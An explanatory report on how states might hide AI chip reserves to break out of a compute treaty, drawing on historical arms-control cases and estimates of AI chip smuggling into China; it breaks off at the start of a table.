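# Hidden AI chip reserves and rapid breakout from a compute treaty

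## What a hidden chip reserve is and what breakout means

A compute treaty is an international agreement that would restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting or monitoring the specialised chips and the large training runs behind the most capable models. Chips are a practical target because training a leading model takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and only a few companies can make them, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for such controls. As of December 2026, no compute treaty is in force. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a mid-2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, neither the US nor China had a comprehensive framework for managing AI's risks at home, let alone with each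 other. Any claim about cheating on a compute treaty therefore rests on analogy with other treaties, measurements of today's industry, or modelling.

Suppose a state joins a compute treaty but doesn't report all of its chips. The chips it reports and places under the treaty's monitoring are its declared chips. It can use the others to train AI models in secret while the treaty lasts, which is covert training, or it can leave them switched off as a hidden reserve and start using them when the treaty ends.

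Covert training produces a model now, but rivals can look for the power use, heat and staff of a working data centre. A reserve produces nothing until the treaty fails, and its chips age in the meantime. It would then give the state a head start, because the state could begin a very large training run while others were still finding hardware.

### Measuring chips and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, defines one H100e in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* as the peak performance of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,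 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

A FLOP is one such arithmetic operation. A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. Chips never work at peak speed throughout a run, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Four quantities then give the size of a run:

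total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

For example, a thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Many newer runs use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the calculations below overestimate how long those runs would take.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formula above, that would take about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. The true record is probably higher, since training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and companies now disclose little about their runs. An estimate posted with *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, based on three months of training at 40 per cent utilisation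 with the computing power a leading company had in late 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10^27. Both figures are inferred from hardware, so 5 × 10^26 remains the largest known run, though one two or three times as large is likely.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre by computing power. It has about 1.11 million H100e, 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). If every chip worked on a single job at 40 per cent utilisation, the site could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. In practice, owners split such sites among many users and tasks.

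The largest site by electrical power is a different one, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses. It draws up to about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at only 818,000 H100e in *AI data centers updates*, because its chips do less work per watt. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment, permits and company disclosures, and expects about 80 per cent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

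China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the whole site six months. These figures will soon be out of date, because the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

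### Two proposed treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published the draft by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 as a model text, with articles and commentary, for a coalition led by the US and China. MIRI thinks that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

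These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the level at which the ban applies. Grok 4 took about 500 times that level. Scher and colleagues chose conservative numbers because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they call their thresholds best guesses.

The chip rules support the training rules by requiring any cluster of more than 16 H100e, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. This is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored hardware too slow to be practical. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the main ban. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, so the cluster rule does much less to enforce the lower threshold.

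The draft counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, whether or not anyone has connected them. A warehouse of unpowered processors would therefore break the agreement just as a secret data centre would. Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole scheme on the same principle, that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, whatever its owner is doing with it. They add that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the only chips left to find are those that existed when the treaty began. A hidden reserve would then be a fixed stock that a state had to set aside before the rules took effect.

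*Plan A* is written as a story. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario by the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, and they describe it as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. After a long negotiation, training resumes under rules that require the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models.

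*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the chips come under control. The two governments order the few firms that design and manufacture AI chips to supply only licensed customers. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for very large data centres, and they expect to miss about 1.5 per cent. The chips they find go into licensed sites that the other country's auditors can enter. The monitoring equipment for those sites does not exist yet, and the planners allow one or two years to get it ready.

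A hidden reserve would lose its relative value slowly under MIRI's draft, which holds training at a fixed ceiling and restricts research into better chips. It could lose value faster under Plan A, in which the two countries raise the permitted level of capability together and keep building data centres. A reserve that looked large in 2029 could be negligible beside the declared chips of 2035, at least for as long as the declared chips survived.

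### Breakout and slow cheating

Breakout is an open or rapid move out of a treaty's limits. The word comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. For a compute treaty, breakout time runs from the decision to leave the limits to the completion of a frontier training run, one as large as the largest known at that moment. It includes the run itself and all the preparation for it, such as installing the chips and supplying them with power.

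Covert training works only if rivals notice nothing for months or years, so the defence against it is detection. A state that breaks out accepts that others will see what it is doing and tries to finish before they can respond, so better detection gives little protection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the methods in their draft for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. A hidden reserve combines the two kinds of cheating, because its owner has to conceal it for as long as the treaty lasts and then use it quickly and more or less openly.

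Violating a treaty also takes far fewer chips than breaking out of it. About 330 H100s running for 90 days would be enough to break MIRI's ban. A frontier training run of the same length takes around 160,000, even using the older Grok 4 figure. A state could therefore hide enough hardware to violate a treaty many times over and still have far too few chips to break out of it.

Scher and colleagues raise breakout time as an objection to their own plan. Because the plan leaves AI chips in existence, a country that decided to violate it might build superintelligence quickly and leave others little time to stop it. They measure breakout to superintelligence, which is a later end point than a frontier training run. They think a violator might need a decade or more if the parties instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can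 keep using present-day AI, and they say they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

Their worry covers all chips, including declared ones, which complicates the case for a hidden reserve. A state with hundreds of thousands of declared chips on its own territory could expel the inspectors and use those chips. A small secret stock would add little to them. The value of a reserve therefore depends on how the treaty ends. A reserve becomes important when the state can't use its declared chips because the treaty has removed them, a rival has destroyed them, or, as in Plan A, the parties have arranged for their destruction if the deal dissolves.

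### How a treaty could end

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes an article that lets a party withdraw lawfully with 12 months' notice. During that year, the treaty's technical body and governing council may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. If the procedure worked, the state would have few or no declared chips by the end of the notice period, and most of its remaining chips would be hidden ones. But giving notice would also warn every rival a year ahead, and the unusually close inspection during that year would make hidden chips easier to find. A state with a reserve might well prefer to leave without giving notice.

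The agreement would collapse much faster if a violation were discovered. Under MIRI's draft, an accused state has five days to answer an inquiry. If the governing council confirms the violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective measures, including targeted cyber or military attacks in extreme cases. The council's first members are the US and China, and it decides by consensus, so an accusation by one against the other could easily lead to deadlock and then to the end of the agreement. The accuser chooses when to make the accusation, which may be before the cheating state has installed anything, and the violation it has found may be the reserve itself.

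Treaties also decay. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. The same post cites the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, though that is as much an example of withdrawal as of decay, since the US left the deal. Plan A says, in a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, that even a well-implemented halt to AI progress would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. This estimate is a judgement and not the output of a model, but a decade is short enough that a state might reasonably plan for the collapse.

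Compute treaties tend to weaken as algorithms improve, a problem most arms treaties don't have. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty was signed could be matched with 10^22 a little over four years later, and sixteen unmonitored H100s could do that training in under three weeks. MIRI's draft restricts AI research as well as chips largely for this reason.

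Mistrust could do the same damage sooner. Scher and colleagues expect that if governments only volunteered their chips for monitoring, the US and China would each assume the other was hiding some, which could undermine the whole agreement. They therefore propose actively searching for chips. If the search left doubt, each side would have a reason to keep its own reserve, even if the other had none.

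## Historical cases of reserves kept for the end of a treaty

States have kept military capacity in reserve under a treaty before. In the 1930s, Japan built support ships that its yards could turn into aircraft carriers. The Soviet Union kept factories ready to make biological weapons after signing a ban on them. Iran kept part of its uranium enrichment industry under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the US and Russia kept large stocks of warheads in storage while treaties limited how many they could deploy. These cases give some evidence on how long a reserve takes to put to use and how rivals react to one, though none is much like a warehouse full of chips.

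### Japanese ships built for conversion

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, with the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. It left support ships out because Britain refused to limit them while France was demanding a large submarine fleet. A navy that wanted more carriers than the treaty allowed could therefore build fast support ships and convert them later.

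Japan included two such ships, the submarine tenders *Tsurugisaki* and *Takasaki*, in its 1934 naval programme. According to the reference website Navypedia, their design allowed for fast conversion into carriers. Japan left the treaty system in the mid-1930s, before it had finished either ship, so both conversions took place after the limits ended.

The conversions were not especially fast. Work on *Takasaki* seems to have begun around the start of 1939 and ended in 1940, when the ship became the carrier *Zuiho*. The Yokosuka navy yard started on *Tsurugisaki* in November 1940 and renamed it *Shoho*. American aircraft sank it in May 1942, so that conversion took at most 18 months. The work was delayed partly because the original diesel engines had proved unsuccessful. The yards replaced them with turbines as part of a more thorough rebuilding than the pre-war plans had provided for. A third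 tender, *Taigei*, had a weak hull that needed strengthening, and was delayed further when American bombs hit it in the yard.

The passenger liners that became the Japanese carriers *Junyo* and *Hiyo* were preparations for a war, not a reserve held under a treaty. The shipyards started both in 1939, several years after Japan left the treaty system, according to an article on Weapons and Warfare, a popular military-history website. Another article on the site nevertheless describes the liners as part of a "shadow" programme to get round the treaty limits, and Haze Gray & Underway, a naval history site, uses the same name. Weapons and Warfare gives a conversion time of eight months, which deserves some caution. Even if that figure is right, the liners were easy to convert because their builders had only reached the main deck, so there was little to tear out.

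Foreign navies learned the details slowly. An August 1943 recognition guide from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) correctly identified *Zuiho* as the former *Takasaki*, but it had question marks beside the ship's displacement and speed. For most other conversions of tenders, liners and oilers, the Division had only reports that they had happened. This is wartime evidence, so it doesn't settle what American analysts suspected in the 1930s. But Japan had to hide only its plan to convert the tenders, since they were real ships and *Tsurugisaki* served openly as one.

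### Soviet factories on standby

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders had already decided by then to set up a large new weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Much of it ran under Biopreparat, a network of about 40 research and production sites that looked civilian but were funded by the Ministry of Defence.

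Part of this network was a reserve in the strict sense. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes a plant at Stepnogorsk as one of six mothballed factories intended for mass production if the country mobilised for total war. Construction began in 1982, next to a civilian biotechnology plant that supplied electricity, heat and a cover story. Stepnogorsk never worked at full capacity. Western experts estimated that it could make 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*. The estimate is for a factory already running and does not cover the time needed to start it up.

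The production lines stood idle, but "mothballed" is slightly misleading because the laboratories at the site worked through the 1980s, and the staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. The Soviet Union was therefore doing both kinds of cheating at one site, running secret research beside idle production equipment. A state with a hidden chip reserve might also run secret research alongside it, since it would want its engineers to stay in practice.

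The biological programme stayed secret for a long time. Zilinskas reports that it was more highly classified than even the nuclear programme, and that very few officials had clearance for it. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed some 70 people, which increased Western suspicions. The first defector from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992.

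The US began closing its own biological weapons programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks, but this did little to reassure the Soviet Union. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB then told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing and that their country had to match it. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials had evidence that this was false but didn't necessarily pass it on. If he is right, one party's honest and fairly open disarmament may not stop the other from keeping a reserve, particularly when officials who want the reserve also control the intelligence.

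### Iran and the calculation of breakout time

Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons contain about 90 per cent. The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Its negotiators judged those limits largely by Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

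The calculation starts from the amount of material in a bomb. Analysts often use 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a standard figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. They work out the enrichment effort needed to produce it, in separative work units, and subtract the effort that has already gone into the country's stockpile. Then they divide by what the centrifuges can do:

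breakout time = (effort for one bomb − effort already in the stockpile) ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each) + time to rearrange the machines

The stockpile matters because most of the effort of enrichment comes early. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. A set of centrifuges that would need a year to make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium would need little more than a month if it started with enough 20 per cent uranium. Halving the number of centrifuges would double either time.

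The table gives the main estimates. Those up to 2020 are from the Arms Control Association, and the last is from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

| Period | Iran's centrifuges and stockpile | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | More than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges running; about 200 kg of gas at 20 per cent, and more at lower levels | 2–3 months |
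| Under the 2015 deal | 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching; at most 300 kg at 3.67 per cent | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | More than 6,100 first-generation and several hundred advanced centrifuges; 1,088 kg at 2–4.5 per cent | 3–6 months |
| 2022 to mid-2025 | Growing use of advanced centrifuges; by late 2024, enough material for over a dozen bombs if enriched further | About a week |

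The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* gives the same official American figures for the periods before and under the deal. The limits would have kept breakout time at a year until about 2026, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. But the US withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Its breakout time fell from a year to about a week in under three years. The later estimates vary a little with their assumptions. In early 2023, Hansler quoted a senior Pentagon official for CNN who put the time at about 12 days.

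The deal also created a hardware reserve by requiring Iran to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and draw on them only for spares. Early figures suggest that Iran's quick recovery did not depend on these machines. The deal let Iran leave 6,104 centrifuges installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. In June 2020 Iran was enriching with just over 6,100 first-generation machines, almost exactly the number it had been allowed to leave installed, so it could have reached that figure without taking any out of storage. Public breakout estimates don't show how many stored machines later went back into use. The larger fall in breakout time came with a bigger, more highly enriched uranium stockpile and newer centrifuges.

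Iran had also gained experience, which can't be put into storage as equipment can. American officials judged in the early 2020s that even if Iran returned to full compliance, its breakout time would be less than a year, because its engineers had learned to run more sophisticated machines.

Breakout time measured only how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. American officials thought turning the enriched gas into a weapon would take about another year, though some of that work could be done during enrichment. An Israeli assessment in June 2020 gave six months for the material and two years for the bomb. Breakout estimates also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although US intelligence had long considered secret ones more likely. Officials used breakout time partly because it helped them explain the deal and win political support for it. Jon Wolfsthal, who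 had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the goal of a one-year breakout time was meant to give other countries time to respond.

A short breakout time also didn't mean that Iran was about to break out. From 2022 until June 2025, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb within about a week but, as far as public evidence shows, it didn't. It told the IAEA about its early breaches in advance, apparently to win relief from sanctions. Israel and the US bombed Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. As of April 2026, the IAEA estimated that Iran still had 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to up to 60 per cent, which its foreign minister said was under rubble.

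### Stored American and Russian warheads

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, plus another 100 launchers out of service (Congressional Budget Office, *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces*, 2020). In arms control, "deployed" roughly means ready to launch (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023), so warheads in storage didn't count toward the limit.

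Both countries made full use of this. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the US has about 3,700 usable warheads and deploys about 1,770 of them. The deployed number is above the treaty limit because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. In its 2010 policy review, the American government openly described the stored warheads as a hedge against technical problems or "a fundamental deterioration of the security environment". The second purpose is very close to that of a chip reserve.

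Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimated how many warheads each country could add and how quickly.

| Where the warheads would go | Extra US warheads | Extra Russian warheads | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 480 | 386 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 950 | 352 | Months (about six for the US) |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 376 | Years |

These are maximum figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads at sea, because fully loading every missile on a submarine would give commanders fewer options.

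The warheads already exist in all three cases, so the times differ because of the delivery systems and their crews. Submarines have to return to port in turn. Land-based missiles need specialised crews, who are in short supply, and at least some would need new hardware to carry several warheads, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The negotiators of New START were worried about breakout, and since they weren't limiting stored warheads, they limited launchers, including those out of service. Knox says this reduced the opportunities for a sudden expansion but didn't remove them. A compute treaty could similarly limit the buildings and power supplies that chips need, as well as the chips.

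New START expired on 5 February 2026, after President Trump declined a Russian offer to respect its main limits for another year (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). There is no public sign of a large upload by either country since the treaty ended, so the times in the table are still estimates.

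### Known reserves and secret ones

Only Japan clearly used its reserve as planned, and doing so took longer than it had hoped. This is a single, old case, but the American estimates for submarines and land-based missiles have a similar explanation, which is that the stored item is ready long before the things it depends on.

The cases show that rivals' fears of a reserve stay limited when it is legal and its size is roughly known. At a Senate hearing reported by Breaking Defense (2026), one witness favoured staying within the New START limits for a year, mainly to stop Russia from "sprinting away from us in an upload campaign". Others in Washington disagreed and wanted a larger American force. Both sides had reasonable estimates to work with. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the US government had "high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale breach,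 even after Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections in 2023. Each country also had its own reserve, which made the other's easier to tolerate.

Iran had no such balance with its rivals. Because its capacity was known, Iran could use it in bargaining, but Israel and the US also knew what to strike. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that treating breakout time as the window for action could be used to justify military strikes.

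While the Soviet factories stayed secret, they couldn't deter anyone or win concessions, because nobody outside knew what they were for, but for years they also provoked no response. The harm came later. Russian officials under President Putin have gone back to denying that the programme was offensive, and in 2016 Zilinskas considered it possible that a new one would follow. A state that hides chips would probably be in the Soviet position. START permitted stored warheads, but under MIRI's draft the chip reserve would itself be a violation, so the state could not admit to the chips to bargain with them.

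Lessons from secret reserves are limited because the historical record contains only the ones that came to light. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. All the weapons programmes involved ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. That is encouraging, but the inspectors were looking for rare, radioactive materials, and AI chips are neither.

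### Where chips differ from warheads and uranium

Fissile material keeps its value for a very long time. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 barely decay over a human lifetime, and countries still rely on old warheads. Tim Morrison, a former national security official, told the same Senate hearing that by 2035 every American warhead will be past its design life, by 30 years on average. He meant this as a warning, but it also shows that a stored weapon can matter for decades.

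Chips lose their relative value much faster, because newer chips outperform and outnumber them. If the computing power of the world's largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, a reserve equal to that centre would have about 3 per cent of the largest one's computing power three years later. The analogy with uranium therefore fits a strict treaty such as MIRI's draft better than Plan A, which lets building continue.

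A stored warhead is also ready to use once a crew has loaded it, whereas a chip is production equipment. A state that had installed all its hidden chips would still need weeks or months of computing to produce a frontier model, and its rivals might be watching during that time. Hidden chips are therefore more like centrifuges, or the production lines at Stepnogorsk, than warheads.

A state could also hide an AI model that it had partly trained before a treaty began. Iran's 20 per cent uranium was valuable because most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done, and a partly trained model could give a state a similar head start. The model would be far easier to conceal than chips, since it would fit on a few disks. MIRI's lower limit for further training of existing models partly addresses this, but a state with a hidden model could still be closer to breakout than it appeared,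 even if inspectors found all its hidden chips.

Breakout time is also harder to define for AI. The uranium calculation uses a fixed target of 25 kilograms, but no fixed amount of computation could serve as the target for AI because algorithms improve so quickly. One untested bomb is of limited use to a state like Iran, which would want several and so would need more time. By contrast, a state needs to train a successful model only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

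Arms-control specialists have recently made a more basic objection to the nuclear analogy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that arms control offers useful methods for AI, such as ways of thinking about inspections and leaked secrets, but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements have worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality and knew that each could destroy the other. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have no such reason for restraint. Both sides could tolerate stored warheads because a few hundred more would not have let either one win. Rivals might find a chip reserve much harder to tolerate if they thought the first successful breakout would decide the outcome.

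Daley also worries that better verification can be self-defeating. More intrusive inspections expose more secrets, and attempts to protect those secrets leave doubts that domestic opponents use to demand further inspections. A search for hidden chips would be especially prone to this problem, because inspectors would want to enter places with no declared connection to AI, including military ones.

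In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people who borrow nuclear ideas for AI move too freely between two different systems. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian programme is diverting material to weapons, while arms-control treaties let one government check another's compliance with agreed limits. Hidden chip reserves involve both problems, since someone has to notice chips leaving civilian channels and a rival government has to judge whether the total threatens it. Panda and McKeon are sympathetic to technical work on AI verification, but they think politics has been the main obstacle to good nuclear verification and expect the same for AI. They also warn that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities encourages governments to plan for the worst case.

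Daley gives a good example of how governments settle such uncertainty. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The parties to a compute treaty would have to make the same kind of judgement about missing chips, and they would need some idea of how many there could be to make it sensibly.

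## How many chips could go missing

To look for hidden chips, the parties to a compute treaty could first estimate how many AI chips the world's factories had made, then subtract the number that owners had declared. The remainder would be broken, miscounted or hidden. Analysts have already tried a rough version of this with public data.

### Chips made, owned and found

Chip production is fairly easy to estimate because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate total production at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of small known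 companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The number is a judgement, because they don't work out how many of the 4.5 million chips investigators could trace. It is also only 5 per cent of production, so if the production estimate were 5 per cent too low, the number of missing chips would double. A reserve of 100,000 chips would be half a per cent of production, too small to detect by subtraction.

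A government could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only about 15 per cent of the chips. A government that also looked for smaller sites would locate more, but it would still depend on owners to tell the truth about the rest.

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may or may not have gone to China. All 136,000 had a known first owner, so a count based on sales would not have shown that any were missing. For this reason, a million is not really an upper limit on how many chips a state could hide. A government could take chips from companies whose purchases are on record and help those companies falsify their declarations.

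Regulators may be able to check locations more directly in future. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues reviewed five kinds of location check and found only two good enough to use now. One is physical inspection, and the other is timing a signal between the chip and trusted servers to calculate the farthest the chip could be from them. A chip in storage could not respond to the signal, but inspectors would at least know which chip to ask about.

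### The evidence from smuggling

Smuggling is the best available measure of how many chips can leave recorded channels. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent, generally legally, in foreign data centres.

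Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting diversions from the legitimate supply chain and by counting sales in China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then bought, so the two counts should be about the same.

Epoch AI tallied alleged diversions from American indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. One of the smaller cases involved six chips moved by a college student, while two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power. In the larger of these two, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. Epoch AI converts that sum to 141,000 H100e. The other case, Megaspeed, accounts for 111,000 H100e.

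Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro equipment arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It takes off about another 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. Then it divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light, which it puts at about 25 per cent:

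smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that is real and arrived ÷ share detected

With the middle value of each assumption, the alleged 282,000 H100e falls to about 150,000 and then rises to about 600,000. Epoch AI's full calculation, which samples each uncertain number at random many times, has a median of 530,000.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25 per cent of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent are. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier shipments too, so the share may well be higher than for drugs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes set only a minimum and that it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of the trade remains hidden.

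To estimate sales, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock banned chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China in those months. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, and averaging the two methods gives the headline figure.

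The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they share some cases and the assumed sales per dealer vary by a factor of about 60. Neither would detect a government programme that bought through its own channels, never advertised for customers and had not yet made a mistake.

The estimate stops at the end of 2025, and cases have continued to appear. In October 2026, American authorities arrested a Californian accused of using false paperwork to send over $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be around 17,000 H100e.

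### Why the estimates seem to disagree

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This is lower than 660,000 mainly because it counts physical chips, while the 660,000 figure is in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's median is 466,000 physical chips, many of them more powerful than an H100. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100e and the older A100 as about a third of one.

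Epoch AI modelled sales partly on the method of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate into 2025. The table gives the medians and 90 per cent ranges that Epoch AI compiled.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100e |
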